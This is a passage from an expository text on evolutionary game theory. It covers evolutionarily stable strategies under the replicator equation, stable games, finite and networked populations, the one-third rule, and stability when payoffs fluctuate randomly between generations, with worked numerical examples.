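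The rate at which H falls, D(x,x) − D(x*,x), is also the rate at which a rare group of x*-users would grow relative to the population, though the proof doesn't require such a group to exist. For example, when hawks make up 10% of a Hawk-Dove population, the average cost in the population is 2.03, while an animal that plays Hawk two thirds of the time has an average cost of 1.07. H is 0.93 at that point and falls at a rate of 0.96.

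Taylor and Jonker first proved a version of this theorem in 1978, for ESSs that meet an extra condition they called regularity. In a pairwise game, regularity requires every strategy that x* does not use to cost strictly more against x* than x* does. They approximated the equation near x* by a linear one and showed that small deviations shrink exponentially. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund proved the theorem without this condition in 1979. They used the product of the shares x_i, each raised to the power x*_i. This product rises exactly when H falls. Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, gave a similar proof and filled gaps in theirs for ESSs that leave some strategies unused.

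Zeeman also showed that in a pairwise game, an ESS that uses every pure strategy attracts every population that contains all of them. All mutants tie with such an ESS, so the average cost exceeds the cost of x* by (x−x*)ᵀC(x−x*), the matrix expression from the tie-break. The sign of this expression depends only on the direction from x* to x, so since it is positive near x*, it is positive everywhere else.

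### An attractor that is not an ESS

The converse of the theorem fails. Zeeman's counterexample is a pairwise game with three strategies and payoff rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). Subtracting each payoff from 6 gives the costs:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to strategy 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Cost to strategy 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Cost to strategy 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

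Each row adds up to 16, so against an even mixture of the three strategies, each strategy loses 16/3, or 5.33. The even mixture is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and every mutant ties with it. To break the tie, the even mixture would have to lose less against a mutant than the mutant loses against itself. Against strategy 1, the even mixture loses (6+9+7)/3 = 7.33, while strategy 1 loses only 6, so the even mixture is not an ESS. If users of strategy 1 make up 10% of the population, they lose 5.40 and the even mixture loses 5.53.

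Yet the mixture attracts nearby populations. Let u and v be the amounts by which the shares of strategies 1 and 2 exceed one third. When both are small, the replicator equation is approximately

du/dt = (17u + 22v)/9 and dv/dt = (−19u − 23v)/9.

The eigenvalues of this system are (−1 ± i√2)/3. Their real part is negative, so deviations shrink in proportion to exp(−t/3). Their imaginary part makes the population circle the equilibrium as it approaches. Solving the full equation numerically, starting with the 10% of newcomers, gives this path:

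| Time | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Relative entropy H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 42.8% | 26.4% | 30.8% | 0.0206 |
| 2 | 42.2% | 25.8% | 32.0% | 0.0204 |
| 4 | 36.2% | 29.9% | 34.0% | 0.0031 |
| 6 | 32.1% | 33.9% | 34.0% | 0.0003 |

Strategy 1 gains at first, as the static comparison predicts, and H more than doubles. But strategy 2 declines because it does badly against strategy 1, and strategy 3 becomes more common. Strategy 1 does best against strategy 2 and worst against strategy 3, so its cost rises above the average by time 2. By time 12, all three shares are within half a percentage point of one third.

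This depends on each individual using a single pure strategy. Suppose instead that every resident chooses among the three strategies with equal probability, and that the only mutants always use strategy 1. When the mutants make up a share ε of the population, they lose 4ε/3 less than the residents, so they keep spreading until no residents are left. Because every resident mixes all three strategies, strategy 2 cannot decline separately from strategy 3, and nothing removes the mutants' advantage.

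Even when each individual uses a pure strategy, only some populations converge to the even mixture. Strategy 3 costs x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃ more than strategy 1. If strategy 1 is at least four times as common as strategy 3, this difference is positive, so strategy 1 becomes more common relative to strategy 3. Strategy 2 also costs more than strategy 1 in these populations, so strategy 1 takes over. The newcomers in the example therefore replace everyone else if they make up at least half the population when they enter. A population using only strategy 1 is also an ESS, because any other strategy costs more in it.

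There are many such games. The game in which Taylor and Jonker's mutants used the proportions 18:17:0 belongs to a family of games that differ in one payoff, α. As long as the equilibrium uses all three strategies, it is an ESS only if α is below 0, but it attracts nearby populations for every α below 3. Taylor and Jonker nevertheless expected biologists to keep using the ESS, which is easier to check and does not depend on exactly how costs translate into growth. They also noted that the two kinds of stability coincide when there are two pure strategies.

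### Games in which growth never helps the mutants

Local superiority guarantees a return only from nearby. For some games we can show that the population reaches equilibrium from almost anywhere. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call a game stable if, in terms of costs,

D(y,y) − D(x,y) ≥ D(y,x) − D(x,x) for all x and y.

Both sides of the condition give the extra cost of using y instead of x, the right-hand side when everyone uses x and the left-hand side when everyone uses y. Applying the condition to mixtures of x and y shows that a mutant group's extra cost never falls as the group grows. Hofbauer and Sandholm call this "self-defeating externalities", meaning that when people switch strategies, the one they adopt becomes less attractive relative to the one they leave.

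Road congestion is the standard example, because a road becomes slower as more drivers choose it. The vaccination game also qualifies, because vaccination becomes less worthwhile as coverage rises. The Stag Hunt and Zeeman's game do not qualify. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare becomes more advantageous relative to hunting stag as more players hunt hare.

If x is a Nash equilibrium x*, the right-hand side of the condition is zero or positive for every y, so the left-hand side is too. Thus x* never costs more than the average, however far the population has moved from it. If the condition holds strictly whenever x and y differ, x* costs less than the average in any other population. Then x* is the only equilibrium, and the relative entropy H falls everywhere else. Under the replicator equation, the population converges to x* from any starting point that includes all the strategies x* uses.

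Sandholm later called these games "contractive". If two populations could each move directly towards lower costs, the distance between them would never increase.

Rock-Paper-Scissors shows why the strict inequality matters. H falls at a rate equal to the extra cost already calculated for the tie-break. If the gain from winning exceeds the penalty for losing, the game is strictly stable and the population spirals inwards. If the two are equal, the condition holds with equality, H stays constant, and the population circles the equilibrium forever. If the penalty is larger, the game is not stable and the population spirals outwards.

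People who choose strategies deliberately may follow a different rule from the replicator equation. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, people move to any strategy whose cost is below average, at a rate proportional to the difference, so they can adopt a strategy that nobody is using. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that this rule leads the population to the set of Nash equilibria in every stable game with smooth costs. A population playing Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal gains and penalties therefore converges under this rule, although it circles forever under the replicator equation.

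A rule that moves the population towards lower costs can fail to converge, even in a stable game. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct an example in which the population's movement always broadly agrees with the cost differences but turns consistently to one side and never settles. They rule this out with a condition called integrability, which roughly means that how strongly people are drawn to one strategy must not, on average, carry information about how well the others are doing. Sandholm wrote in 2015 that it was still an open question whether imitation-based rules other than the replicator equation always converge in strictly stable games.

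Stability can be lost when a game has infinitely many strategies, as in the war of attrition, where two players wait for a prize until one gives up. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that this game is stable with finitely many waiting times, but Anderson and colleagues found that it can fail to converge with a continuum of them. Convergence stability also matters when a population is concentrated near one value of a continuous trait. In *Stability of the Replicator Equation for a Single-Species*, Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005) report that a singular strategy that resists its neighbours but is not convergence stable is unstable under the replicator equation.

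### Overshooting when generations are separate

The proof for the replicator equation assumes that shares change continuously. If a whole generation reproduces at once, the population can overshoot the equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker gave an example in which an ESS attracts nearby populations in continuous time but not when generations are separate, because each step moves the population slightly farther from the equilibrium as it circles.

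Computer scientists use a similar rule, called multiplicative weights, to make repeated choices such as how to divide internet traffic among routes. In each round, every share changes to

x_i (1 − αD(i,x))/(1 − αD(x,x)),

where the step size α determines how strongly shares respond to costs. Consider Rock-Paper-Scissors with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, counting gains as negative costs. For populations close to the even mixture, which is an ESS, a step size of 0.2 reduces the distance from the mixture by about 1.8% per round, while a step size of 1 increases it by about 9%. The dividing line is α = 0.5.

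Avramopoulos proves that an ESS of any population game with continuous costs is asymptotically stable under multiplicative weights if the step size α is adjusted from round to round by a suitable rule. The proof uses relative entropy again and gives the rule explicitly. Other step sizes can produce chaotic behaviour even in simple games. Franz Weissing stated in 1991 that, if α is small enough, an ESS using every strategy attracts all populations that contain every strategy, but he never published a proof. Avramopoulos could not prove this for a constant step size.

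Avramopoulos also explains why a linear approximation cannot replace the entropy argument in general. In pairwise games where both players always have the same payoff, a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. Checking eigenvalues is quick, but recognising an ESS in these games is coNP-complete. If eigenvalues always determined whether a strategy is stable, every problem in NP could be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

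### When players also have changing states

In all these models, an individual's cost depends only on its strategy and the population. In many situations, cost also depends on the individual's state, which past choices affect. For example, a phone that transmits at high power gets a clearer signal but drains its battery and may soon have to stop transmitting. A mean field game models a very large population of such players, each of whom responds to the overall distribution of states and actions.

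*Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games* (Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues, 2025) applies evolutionary stability to these games. A strategy here is a policy that specifies an action for each state. Players' states change according to their policies, while players occasionally switch policies after comparing long-run average rewards. At equilibrium, the distribution of states is steady and every policy in use is among the best available.

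If one policy is strictly better than all the others at the equilibrium, populations near the equilibrium return to it. Pedroso and colleagues prove this for a wide range of switching rules, including imitation, without restricting how fast states change.

Equilibria that mix several policies are harder to analyze, because the mix of policies in the population can change while players' states are still adjusting to their last change of policy. The results for these equilibria require states to change much faster than policies, so that we can treat the states as settled and examine the resulting ordinary population game. If that game is stable, then under certain rules for comparing policies, the population eventually comes within any chosen distance of the set of equilibria and stays there, though a smaller distance may require a greater difference in speed. If the game is not stable but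 a set of equilibria meets a version of Taylor and Jonker's regularity condition, the same holds for populations that start close enough to that set.

These results guarantee that the population stays near equilibrium, but not that it converges exactly. They also do not cover imitation, except when the remaining game has a potential function, a single quantity whose slopes give the rewards of every policy. Congestion games are the usual example. Even then, if players can only copy one another, every policy used in the equilibria must be present at the start.

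Pedroso and colleagues test the theory on phones that share a wireless channel. Each phone has one of four battery levels and can choose between low and high power when its battery is full enough. This gives four policies and 16 combinations of policy and battery level. Different mixes of policies can produce the same overall pattern of transmissions, so the equilibria form a set instead of a single point. Checking the set's stability still requires only the eigenvalues of a three-by-three matrix, and the set passes the check. In simulations with 1,000 phones, the population approached the set and then fluctuated around its edge.

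## Small populations and networks

In a population of 1,000, the smallest group of mutants is one individual, a share of 0.1%. The continuum model has no such minimum. It also assumes that residents and mutants face the same mixture of strategies, which is not quite true in a finite population because no individual meets itself.

### Comparing costs among N individuals

Suppose M of N individuals use y, the rest use x, and everyone meets everyone else equally often. A mutant meets M−1 mutants and N−M residents, while a resident meets M mutants and N−M−1 residents. Their average costs are

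mutant: [(N−M)D(y,x) + (M−1)D(y,y)]/(N−1)

resident: [(N−M−1)D(x,x) + M·D(x,y)]/(N−1).

A lone mutant never meets its own kind, so D(y,y) drops out. Each resident does meet the mutant, and so meets one fewer resident than the mutant does. A mutant that harms the residents it meets therefore gains an advantage over them. Schaffer showed in 1988 that this makes the stable mixture in Hawk-Dove more aggressive in smaller populations. In Conitzer's version, residents must play Hawk with probability N/(2(N−2)) for a lone mutant to have no advantage. This probability is 62.5% in a population of 10 and 51% in a population of 100, compared with 50% in a continuum.

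The correction shrinks as N grows, but Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, shows that it can still decide ties in a population of any size. Let a and b again be the mutant's extra costs against residents and against mutants. Multiplied by N−1, its extra cost in the whole population is

(N−M−1)a + (M−1)b + D(y,x) − D(x,y).

If a is not zero, its term outweighs the others once N is large enough. If a is zero, N disappears from the expression. Neill calls x a large population ESS if it does better than any fixed number of mutants once the population is large enough. For this, every other strategy y must meet two conditions:

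1. D(y,x) ≥ D(x,x).
2. If D(y,x) = D(x,x), then D(y,y) ≥ D(x,y) and D(y,x) > D(x,y).

One of Neill's examples, converted to costs, passes the usual test but fails this one:

| | Against a resident | Against a mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a resident | 0 | 2 |
| Cost to a mutant | 0 | 3 |

Mutants do as well as residents against residents but worse than residents against mutants, so the resident strategy is an ESS. But a lone mutant loses nothing, while each resident loses 2/(N−1) from meeting it. With two mutants, each mutant loses 3/(N−1) and each resident 4/(N−1). The losses are equal with three mutants, and residents do better with four or more. Neill therefore expects a few mutants to survive in a population of any size. They could matter later if another type arrives and the two do very well against each other.

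This prediction assumes that selection is much stronger than chance. In a population of 1,001, the lone mutant's advantage is only 0.002. Ordinary variation in the number of offspring would usually eliminate three mutants within a few dozen generations.

The opposite disagreement arises if mutants are generous. Suppose anyone who meets a resident loses 1 and anyone who meets a mutant loses nothing. In a continuum, residents and mutants always lose the same amount, so the resident strategy is only neutrally stable. In a finite population, a mutant does not benefit from its own generosity, so it always loses 1/(N−1) more than a resident, and the resident strategy is a large population ESS.

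### The chance that one mutant takes over

Comparing costs shows which type tends to increase. In a finite population, chance can still eliminate a favoured mutant or carry a disfavoured one to fixation, when the whole population descends from it.

Biologists often calculate the probability of fixation with the Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. Let fitness be exp(−w × cost), where w is the strength of selection. (Many papers use 1 − w + w × payoff, which gives the same results when w is small.) If Δ_i is a mutant's extra cost when there are i mutants, the next change in their number is exp(wΔ_i) times as likely to be a loss as a gain. The probability that a single mutant's descendants take over is

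ρ = 1/(1 + Σ exp[w(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k)]), summed over k from 1 to N−1.

If strategies do not affect costs, every term in the sum is 1 and ρ = 1/N, the usual neutral benchmark. A mutant can exceed this benchmark and still be unlikely to reach fixation. In a population of 1,000, for example, a mutant with a constant advantage of 1% takes over about 1% of the time, ten times as often as a neutral one.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, proposed a definition of stability that uses this benchmark. A resident strategy is an ESS_N, meaning an ESS in a population of size N, if two conditions hold for every mutant strategy:

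1. A lone mutant has a higher cost than the residents, so selection opposes invasion.
2. The mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N, so selection opposes replacement.

A population can pass one test and fail the other. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, count eight possible combinations of results when each of two strategies is tested as a mutant against the other. Selection opposes the generous mutants on both tests. With Neill's original payoffs as fitness, their fixation probability is 20% below the neutral value at every population size.

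### The one-third rule

If selection is weak enough, we can replace exp(z) by 1 + z in the formula for ρ. Each Δ_i appears in N−i of the sums, so

1/ρ ≈ N + w Σ (N−i)Δ_i.

A mutant therefore beats the neutral benchmark if the average of Δ_i, weighted by N−i, is negative. In a pairwise game, Δ_i changes linearly with i, so this average equals the extra cost at the weighted average of i. That value of i is (N+1)/3, which is about a third of the population when N is large.

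By the one-third rule, a mutant in a large population under weak selection takes over more often than a neutral one if its cost is lower than the residents' when it makes up a third of the population. A mutant that does worse than the residents when rare meets this condition only if its invasion barrier is below one third.

*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains where the weights come from. Most attempted invasions end early, so the population spends more time with few mutants than with many. Among the steps that change the number of mutants, the average number taken with i mutants present is proportional to N−i. Over a whole attempted invasion, individuals meet residents about twice as often as they meet mutants.

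Nowak and colleagues used the rule to explain how cooperation could start from a single individual. In their example, players repeat a game, scoring 5 each time they cheat a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for being cheated. The residents always cheat, while a mutant cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. If each pair plays n rounds, the barrier is 1/(2n−3), so selection favours the mutant's fixation when n is greater than 3.

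The rule also applies to the population of A-users that resists B-users up to a share of 0.3. With i mutants present, a B-user's extra cost is

Δ_i = (3N + 1 − 10i)/(N−1).

A lone B-user does worse than the residents in any population of more than three. But the weighted average of Δ_i is −(N+7)/(3(N−1)), which is negative at every population size, so if selection is weak enough, a single B-user is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. Strategy A is therefore not an ESS_N, even though it is an ESS with a uniform barrier of 30%.

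How weak selection must be depends on the population size. The full formula gives these results for 100 individuals:

| Strength of selection w | Fixation probability of one B-user, relative to a neutral mutant |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |

The B-user's advantage over a neutral mutant never exceeds about 4%, because 0.3 is close to one third, and it disappears when w is slightly below 0.01. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* traces this to the product Nw. B-users have to increase against selection until they reach 30% of the population, and the total selection against them is proportional to Nw.

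Sample and Allen (2016) prove in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* that the order in which we take the two limits matters. If we first make selection weak and then let the population grow, the one-third rule holds. If we fix the strength of selection, w, and let the population grow first, selection opposes the fixation of any mutant that does worse when rare. For a fixed w, the range of population sizes in which selection favours the mutant's fixation can be narrow. Taylor and colleagues give an example with a barrier of 2/9, where this range is 10 to 76.

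Ohtsuki and colleagues add that stronger selection makes the requirement stricter. As Nw increases from near zero, the highest barrier at which selection still favours fixation falls from one third towards zero.

The order of the limits does not affect which of two strategies replaces the other more easily. In the example with 100 individuals, a single B-user among A-users is exp(199w) times as likely to take over as a single A-user among B-users, or 2.7 times as likely when w is 0.005. Under weak selection in a large population, the risk-dominant strategy, the one with the higher barrier, always replaces the other more easily.

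The one-third rule holds beyond the Moran process. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Lessard and Ladret with extending it to a very wide class of models in population genetics, though it also discusses exceptions. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold if population size fluctuates.

### Mutants that closely resemble the residents

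If a mutant differs only slightly from the residents, their costs are nearly equal and selection is weak. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show that no population size, however large, guarantees that selection against such mutants when they are rare is also selection against their fixation.

In their model, individuals form random groups of n and contribute to a public good. An individual that contributes z to a total of τ has a net cost of C(z) − B(τ), where C is the cost of contributing and B is the benefit that every member receives. The residents' contribution, X, is an evolutionarily singular strategy, so the outcome for similar mutants depends on how sharply the two functions curve. Write C″ for the second derivative of C at X and B″ for that of B at the group total nX. Selection opposes the invasion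 of similar mutants but favours their fixation if B″ is positive and

B″ < C″(N−1)/(N−n) < [1 + 2(n−1)/N]B″.

The first inequality puts a lone mutant at a disadvantage. The second is enough to give mutants an advantage once there are two of them, because the accelerating benefit means that players who contribute similar amounts do better together. For any N larger than n, some functions meet both conditions.

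In Molina and Earn's example, N = 200, n = 5, B(τ) = τ² and C(z) is approximately 2z + 1.0093z². Each resident contributes 0.2571. A lone mutant whose contribution differs from this by δ has an extra cost of 0.029δ². The extra cost per mutant is −0.010δ² when there are two mutants and −3.9δ² when there are 100. Mutants are at a disadvantage only when there is just one, so selection favours their fixation overall. Molina and Earn confirmed this with ten million simulations for each mutant strategy they tested.

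A mutant whose contribution differs by 0.01 has a fixation probability of about 0.513%, only slightly above the 0.5% for a neutral mutant. In an infinite population, the same game has an ESS at a contribution of 0.2506, but the invasion barrier of that ESS is only 0.12%, less than one individual in 200.

The infinite-population test can still work in some games despite Molina and Earn's result, which uses a different cost function for each population size and requires mutants similar enough to the residents for that size. For a fixed game, they prove that an infinite-population ESS has a counterpart that resists both invasion and fixation in every sufficiently large population if C″ is greater than (2n−1)B″. This always holds if contributions bring diminishing benefits, so that B″ is negative. If C″ is less than (2n−1)B″, whether the counterpart resists both depends on how differences in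 fitness change the numbers of each type, however large the population is, and the infinite model leaves out that information.

### When individuals meet only their neighbours

The models so far assume that every individual interacts with every other. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, instead place N individuals on a random network in which each has k neighbours. An individual's fitness depends on its interactions with its neighbours, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen neighbour.

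Because offspring settle beside their parents, even rare mutants often have neighbours of their own type. In the model, each individual has k neighbours. A share 1/(k−1) of them are its own type for this reason, and the rest resemble a random sample of the population. A rare mutant therefore meets its own type about half the time if it has three neighbours, and about a ninth of the time if it has ten.

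Dubey and Chakraborty allow two types of mutant to be present at once. They call a resident strategy an ESS_{N,k} if it meets two conditions:

1. The residents have higher fitness than each type of mutant.
2. Each mutant type's fixation probability is below its initial share of the population, which is its chance under neutrality.

With a single mutant in a large population, their formulas for these conditions reduce to

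D(y,y) + (k−2)D(y,x) > (k−1)D(x,x)

(2k−1)a + (k+1)b > 0.

If the mutant does worse when rare but better when common, the last inequality holds only when the barrier is above (k+1)/(3k). This threshold is 44% with three neighbours and 37% with ten, and it approaches one third as k grows. A resident strategy with a barrier of 40% meets the condition only if individuals have six or more neighbours. The A-users, whose barrier is 30%, fail it on every network.

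Dubey and Chakraborty applied their general formulas to three-strategy games in populations of 11 to 200, each with nine mutants of one type and one of the other.

| Game | Infinite, well-mixed population | Network with few neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Every pure strategy is an ESS | Only the strategy that does best against itself resists |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, with Paper doing best against itself | No pure strategy is an ESS | Paper resists |
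| Hawk-Dove-Bourgeois | Bourgeois is an ESS | Bourgeois does not resist |

In each game, the result changes at a critical number of neighbours, which depends on the costs and the population size. The formulas assume that selection is weak and that the types of an individual's neighbours depend only on its own type. They are probably least reliable in the smallest populations, where two neighbours often have other neighbours in common. In a population of 11, ten mutants make up all but one of the individuals, so resistance to them is weak evidence of resistance to rare invaders.

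In the coordination game, players do best by matching each other, so a cluster of mutants can do well if its members mostly match one another, even though an isolated mutant would fail. Dubey and Chakraborty suggest that small groups could overturn a social convention in this way.

Having few neighbours can also protect residents. Suppose Scissors loses nothing against Paper but 1 against itself, and Paper loses 0.3 against itself. A rare Scissors-user among Paper-users loses 0.5 on average with three neighbours, 0.33 with four and 0.25 with five. Paper therefore resists the invasion of Scissors with three or four neighbours but not with five. (It must pass the fixation test as well.)

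In the third game, a Bourgeois animal plays Hawk when it owns a resource and Dove when it intrudes. Dubey and Chakraborty suggest that Bourgeois fails on sparse networks because Hawk mutants can avoid costly fights there and Dove mutants can avoid repeated displacement. But with the standard payoffs, in which fights cost more than the resource is worth, their two-strategy formulas give no critical number of neighbours, and Bourgeois resists either mutant alone on every network. The failure must therefore depend on both mutants being present or on the particular payoffs Dubey and Chakraborty used.

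## Costs that change from one generation to the next

In a finite population, individuals differ in luck, but these differences average out as the population grows. The effects of a drought or a hard winter don't average out this way, because they hit every user of a strategy at once. The strategy's cost then varies from one generation to the next, so a comparison to determine whether one strategy can invade another must use the right average across generations.

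### Why the logarithm comes first

Suppose residents survive to breed with probability 0.4 in every generation, while mutants survive with probability 0.9 in one generation and 0.1 in the next. If births are equal, the mutants die out even though their average survival rate is higher, at 0.5. Survival rates multiply across generations because the survivors of one generation are the parents of the next. Over two generations, the mutants' rate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the residents' is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the ratio of mutants to residents is multiplied by 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56.

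Logarithms turn these products into sums. If cost is the negative logarithm of survival, the mutants' cost alternates between 0.11 and 2.30 and averages 1.20, while the residents' cost is always 0.92. We therefore average survival over the individuals within a generation, take the logarithm, and then average across generations. (The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean, which is 0.3 for the mutants.)

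The same average applies when good and bad generations come in random order. If they are equally likely, the expected ratio of mutants to residents rises by 25% per generation, but the ratio falls in most possible histories. After 20 generations it has risen in about 13% of histories, and after 100 in about one in 300. The expected value keeps rising only because the ratio becomes enormous in those few histories.

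A strategy that mixes the risky and steady options can beat either one alone. Suppose a quarter of a mutant's offspring take the risky option and the rest take the steady one. The offspring's average survival alternates between 0.525 and 0.325, so the ratio of mutants to steady residents rises by 6.6% over two generations. Biologists call this bet hedging, which means giving up some average success (here, relative to the risky option) in return for smaller swings.

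### Games with random payoffs

Zheng and colleagues extended evolutionary stability to costs that change between generations in 2017, according to a review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Evolutionary Stability in Stochastic Environments*. They called a resident strategy stochastically evolutionarily stable if the probability that any given mutant dies out can be brought as close to one as we like by making the mutant rare enough at the start. Feng and colleagues extended the theory to games with more than two types in 2022. Li, Feng and colleagues then defined the matching equilibrium in *Noise-induced stochastic Nash equilibrium* (2023). Dhaker Kroumi's *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* settles the cases that these tests left undecided.

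Kroumi's model has an infinite population, separate generations and random pairwise meetings. In each generation, nature draws a new table giving the number of offspring that a user of each pure strategy leaves against each opponent. The draws are independent, and everyone in a generation faces the same table. Let f(y,x) be the average number of offspring of a y-user among x-users in one generation. The invasion exponent is

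Q(y,x) = E[ln f(y,x)] − E[ln f(x,x)],

where E is the average over all possible tables. If D is the average of −ln f across generations, Q is D(x,x) − D(y,x), the residents' cost minus the mutant's. Mutants grow when rare if Q is positive and die out if it is negative. A strategy x is a stochastic Nash equilibrium if no mutant has a positive Q against it.

One game Li and colleagues study is a Stag Hunt with unreliable stags. A hare hunter always leaves four offspring. Two stag hunters who meet leave ten each in most generations but almost none in bad ones, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter always leaves almost none. Suppose one generation in ten is bad. Stag hunters who meet each other still average nine offspring each, so Stag would be an ESS if payoffs were fixed at their averages.

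With random payoffs, Stag is not even an equilibrium. If "almost none" means 0.01 offspring, a mutant that always hunts hare has a Q of −0.22 among stag hunters. But a mutant that hunts hare a tenth of the time has a Q of +0.32, because it loses little in good generations and does far better in bad ones. Comparing only pure mutants with the residents misses this invader, although in a fixed environment it would be enough to find any mutant that strictly invades.

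The game has three equilibria: hunting hare always, about half the time, and about a fifth of the time. Every mutant has a strictly negative Q against each of them. This would be impossible for the two mixed equilibria in a fixed environment, where some mutants always tie with a mixed equilibrium.

### What a tie requires

Ties between strategies are harder to produce when fitness fluctuates. Steady survival of 0.3 ties with survival that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, since both give 0.09 over two generations. But a strategy that uses each option half the time within every generation survives at rates of 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 0.12. Whenever two strategies have the same average log fitness but differ in some generations, a mixture of them beats both. A resident population using either one could not be at equilibrium, because the mixture would invade.

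At a stochastic Nash equilibrium, a tied mutant must therefore have the same fitness as the residents, when both meet residents, in almost every environment ("almost" allows exceptions with probability zero). Only meetings with mutants can then separate the two types. Let α be a mutant's fitness against mutants and β a resident's fitness against mutants, each divided by the residents' fitness among themselves in that generation. If z is the ratio of mutants to residents, the next generation's ratio is

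z(1+αz)/(1+βz).

When z is small, the average change in its logarithm is approximately −Hz, where

H = E[β − α].

The residents resist the mutants if H is positive, and the mutants spread if H is negative. In a fixed environment, this is the ordinary tie-break rule.

Dividing by the residents' fitness gives more weight to bad generations, which can reverse the result. In one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a draw yields 1 offspring, a loss yields 0.1, and a win yields 2.9 in good generations and 1.1 in bad ones, which are equally likely. Compared with a draw, a win adds 1.0 offspring on average and a loss subtracts 0.9, so the even mixture is an ESS of the game with average payoffs. Rock mutants always leave 1 offspring against each other. Against any opponent, the residents leave 1.33 in good generations and 0.73 in bad ones, an average of 1.03.

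Relative to the residents, however, α is 0.75 in good generations and 1.36 in bad ones, an average of 1.06, while β is always 1. H is therefore negative, and the mutants spread. With swings this large, the average gain must exceed the penalty by about 0.25 for the even mixture to be stable.

### When the first-order term vanishes

If H is zero, the outcome depends on smaller terms:

K = ½E[α² − β²] and V = E[(α − β)²].

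Because α and β now have equal averages, K is half the difference between their variances. K is positive if the mutants' fitness against mutants varies more than the residents' does, and this extra variation lowers the average logarithm of the mutants' fitness. V measures how much the difference between the two types fluctuates.

Kroumi illustrates this with a game in which every average payoff is 2. With two pure strategies and swings of 0.4, two players who meet leave 2.4 offspring each if they use the same strategy and 1.6 each if they use different ones. In each generation, there is a 50% chance that these two numbers are swapped. If payoffs were fixed at their averages, no strategy would have an advantage.

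Suppose the residents use each strategy half the time. They leave 2 offspring whoever they meet, while mutants that use only one strategy leave 2.4 against each other in some generations and 1.6 in others. When mutants make up 10% of the population, their fitness is 2.04 in the first kind of generation and 1.96 in the second. One generation of each kind multiplies their numbers by 3.9984 and the residents' by 4, so the ratio of mutants to residents falls by 0.04%. At a share of 1%, it falls by 0.0004%. Here H is 0 and K is 0.02, and Kroumi proves that the mutants' share approaches zero with probability one from any starting share. Li and colleagues had found this equilibrium but had not determined whether it was stable.

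The table below lists all the outcomes. "Escape" means that the mutants' share eventually exceeds some small threshold, not necessarily that they take over. The rows with Q = 0 assume that the residents are at equilibrium.

| Result of the tests | Rare mutants | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Q < 0 | Disappear | Exponential, at rate Q |
| Q = 0, H > 0 | Disappear | Share approaches 1/(Ht) after t generations |
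| Q = 0, H = 0, K > 0 | Disappear | Share falls roughly as 1/√t |
| Q = 0, H = 0, V = 0 | Keep the same share | No change |
| Q = 0, H = 0, K ≤ 0, V > 0 | Escape | Average time is finite only if K < −V |
| Q = 0, H < 0 | Escape | Average time is finite |
| Q > 0 | Escape | Average time is finite |

In cases where mutants disappear, the probability that they do so is close to one if they start rare enough. A tenfold drop in their share takes ten times as many generations if the share falls as 1/t, but about a hundred times as many if it falls as 1/√t. A biologist could easily mistake such a slow decline for neutrality.

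Escape can be just as slow. In another of Kroumi's games, residents that mix two strategies evenly resist mutants that play only one of them, but a mutant that plays the first strategy 44% of the time escapes. In simulations, this mutant took about 13 million generations on average to grow from 2% to 2.5% of the population. Kroumi acknowledges that random sampling in a finite population may outweigh effects this weak.

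A higher geometric mean fitness also does not guarantee a better chance of taking over when the population is small. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites a result by Weissman and colleagues for two types whose geometric mean fitnesses differ by about 0.01. The order of their fixation probabilities reverses at a population size of around 100.

### A field test with desert seeds

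Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert face large swings in rainfall. Each year some of a plant's seeds germinate and the rest stay dormant in the soil. Suppose a germinating seed leaves ten seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, wet and dry years are equally likely, and 60% of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed germinates, each leaves five seeds on average, but the line dies out in the first dry year. If 47% germinate each year, the line grows by about 26% a year in the long run, ignoring crowding, and no other constant fraction gives faster growth.

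Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, used this kind of reasoning to predict germination fractions for ten species. Their model includes crowding, so the best fraction depends on what other plants do. Let residents germinate a fraction g of their seeds and rare mutants a fraction g′. The mutants' long-run growth rate is

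r(g,g′) = E[ln(g′Ks/(1+agn) + (1−g′)s₀)].

Here K is the number of seeds a germinating seed would produce that year without crowding, and s and s₀ are the survival rates of fresh and dormant seeds. n is the density of resident seeds, and a measures how strongly seedlings compete. The mutants are too rare to affect crowding. A fraction g is an ESS if r(g,g′) is negative for every other g′.

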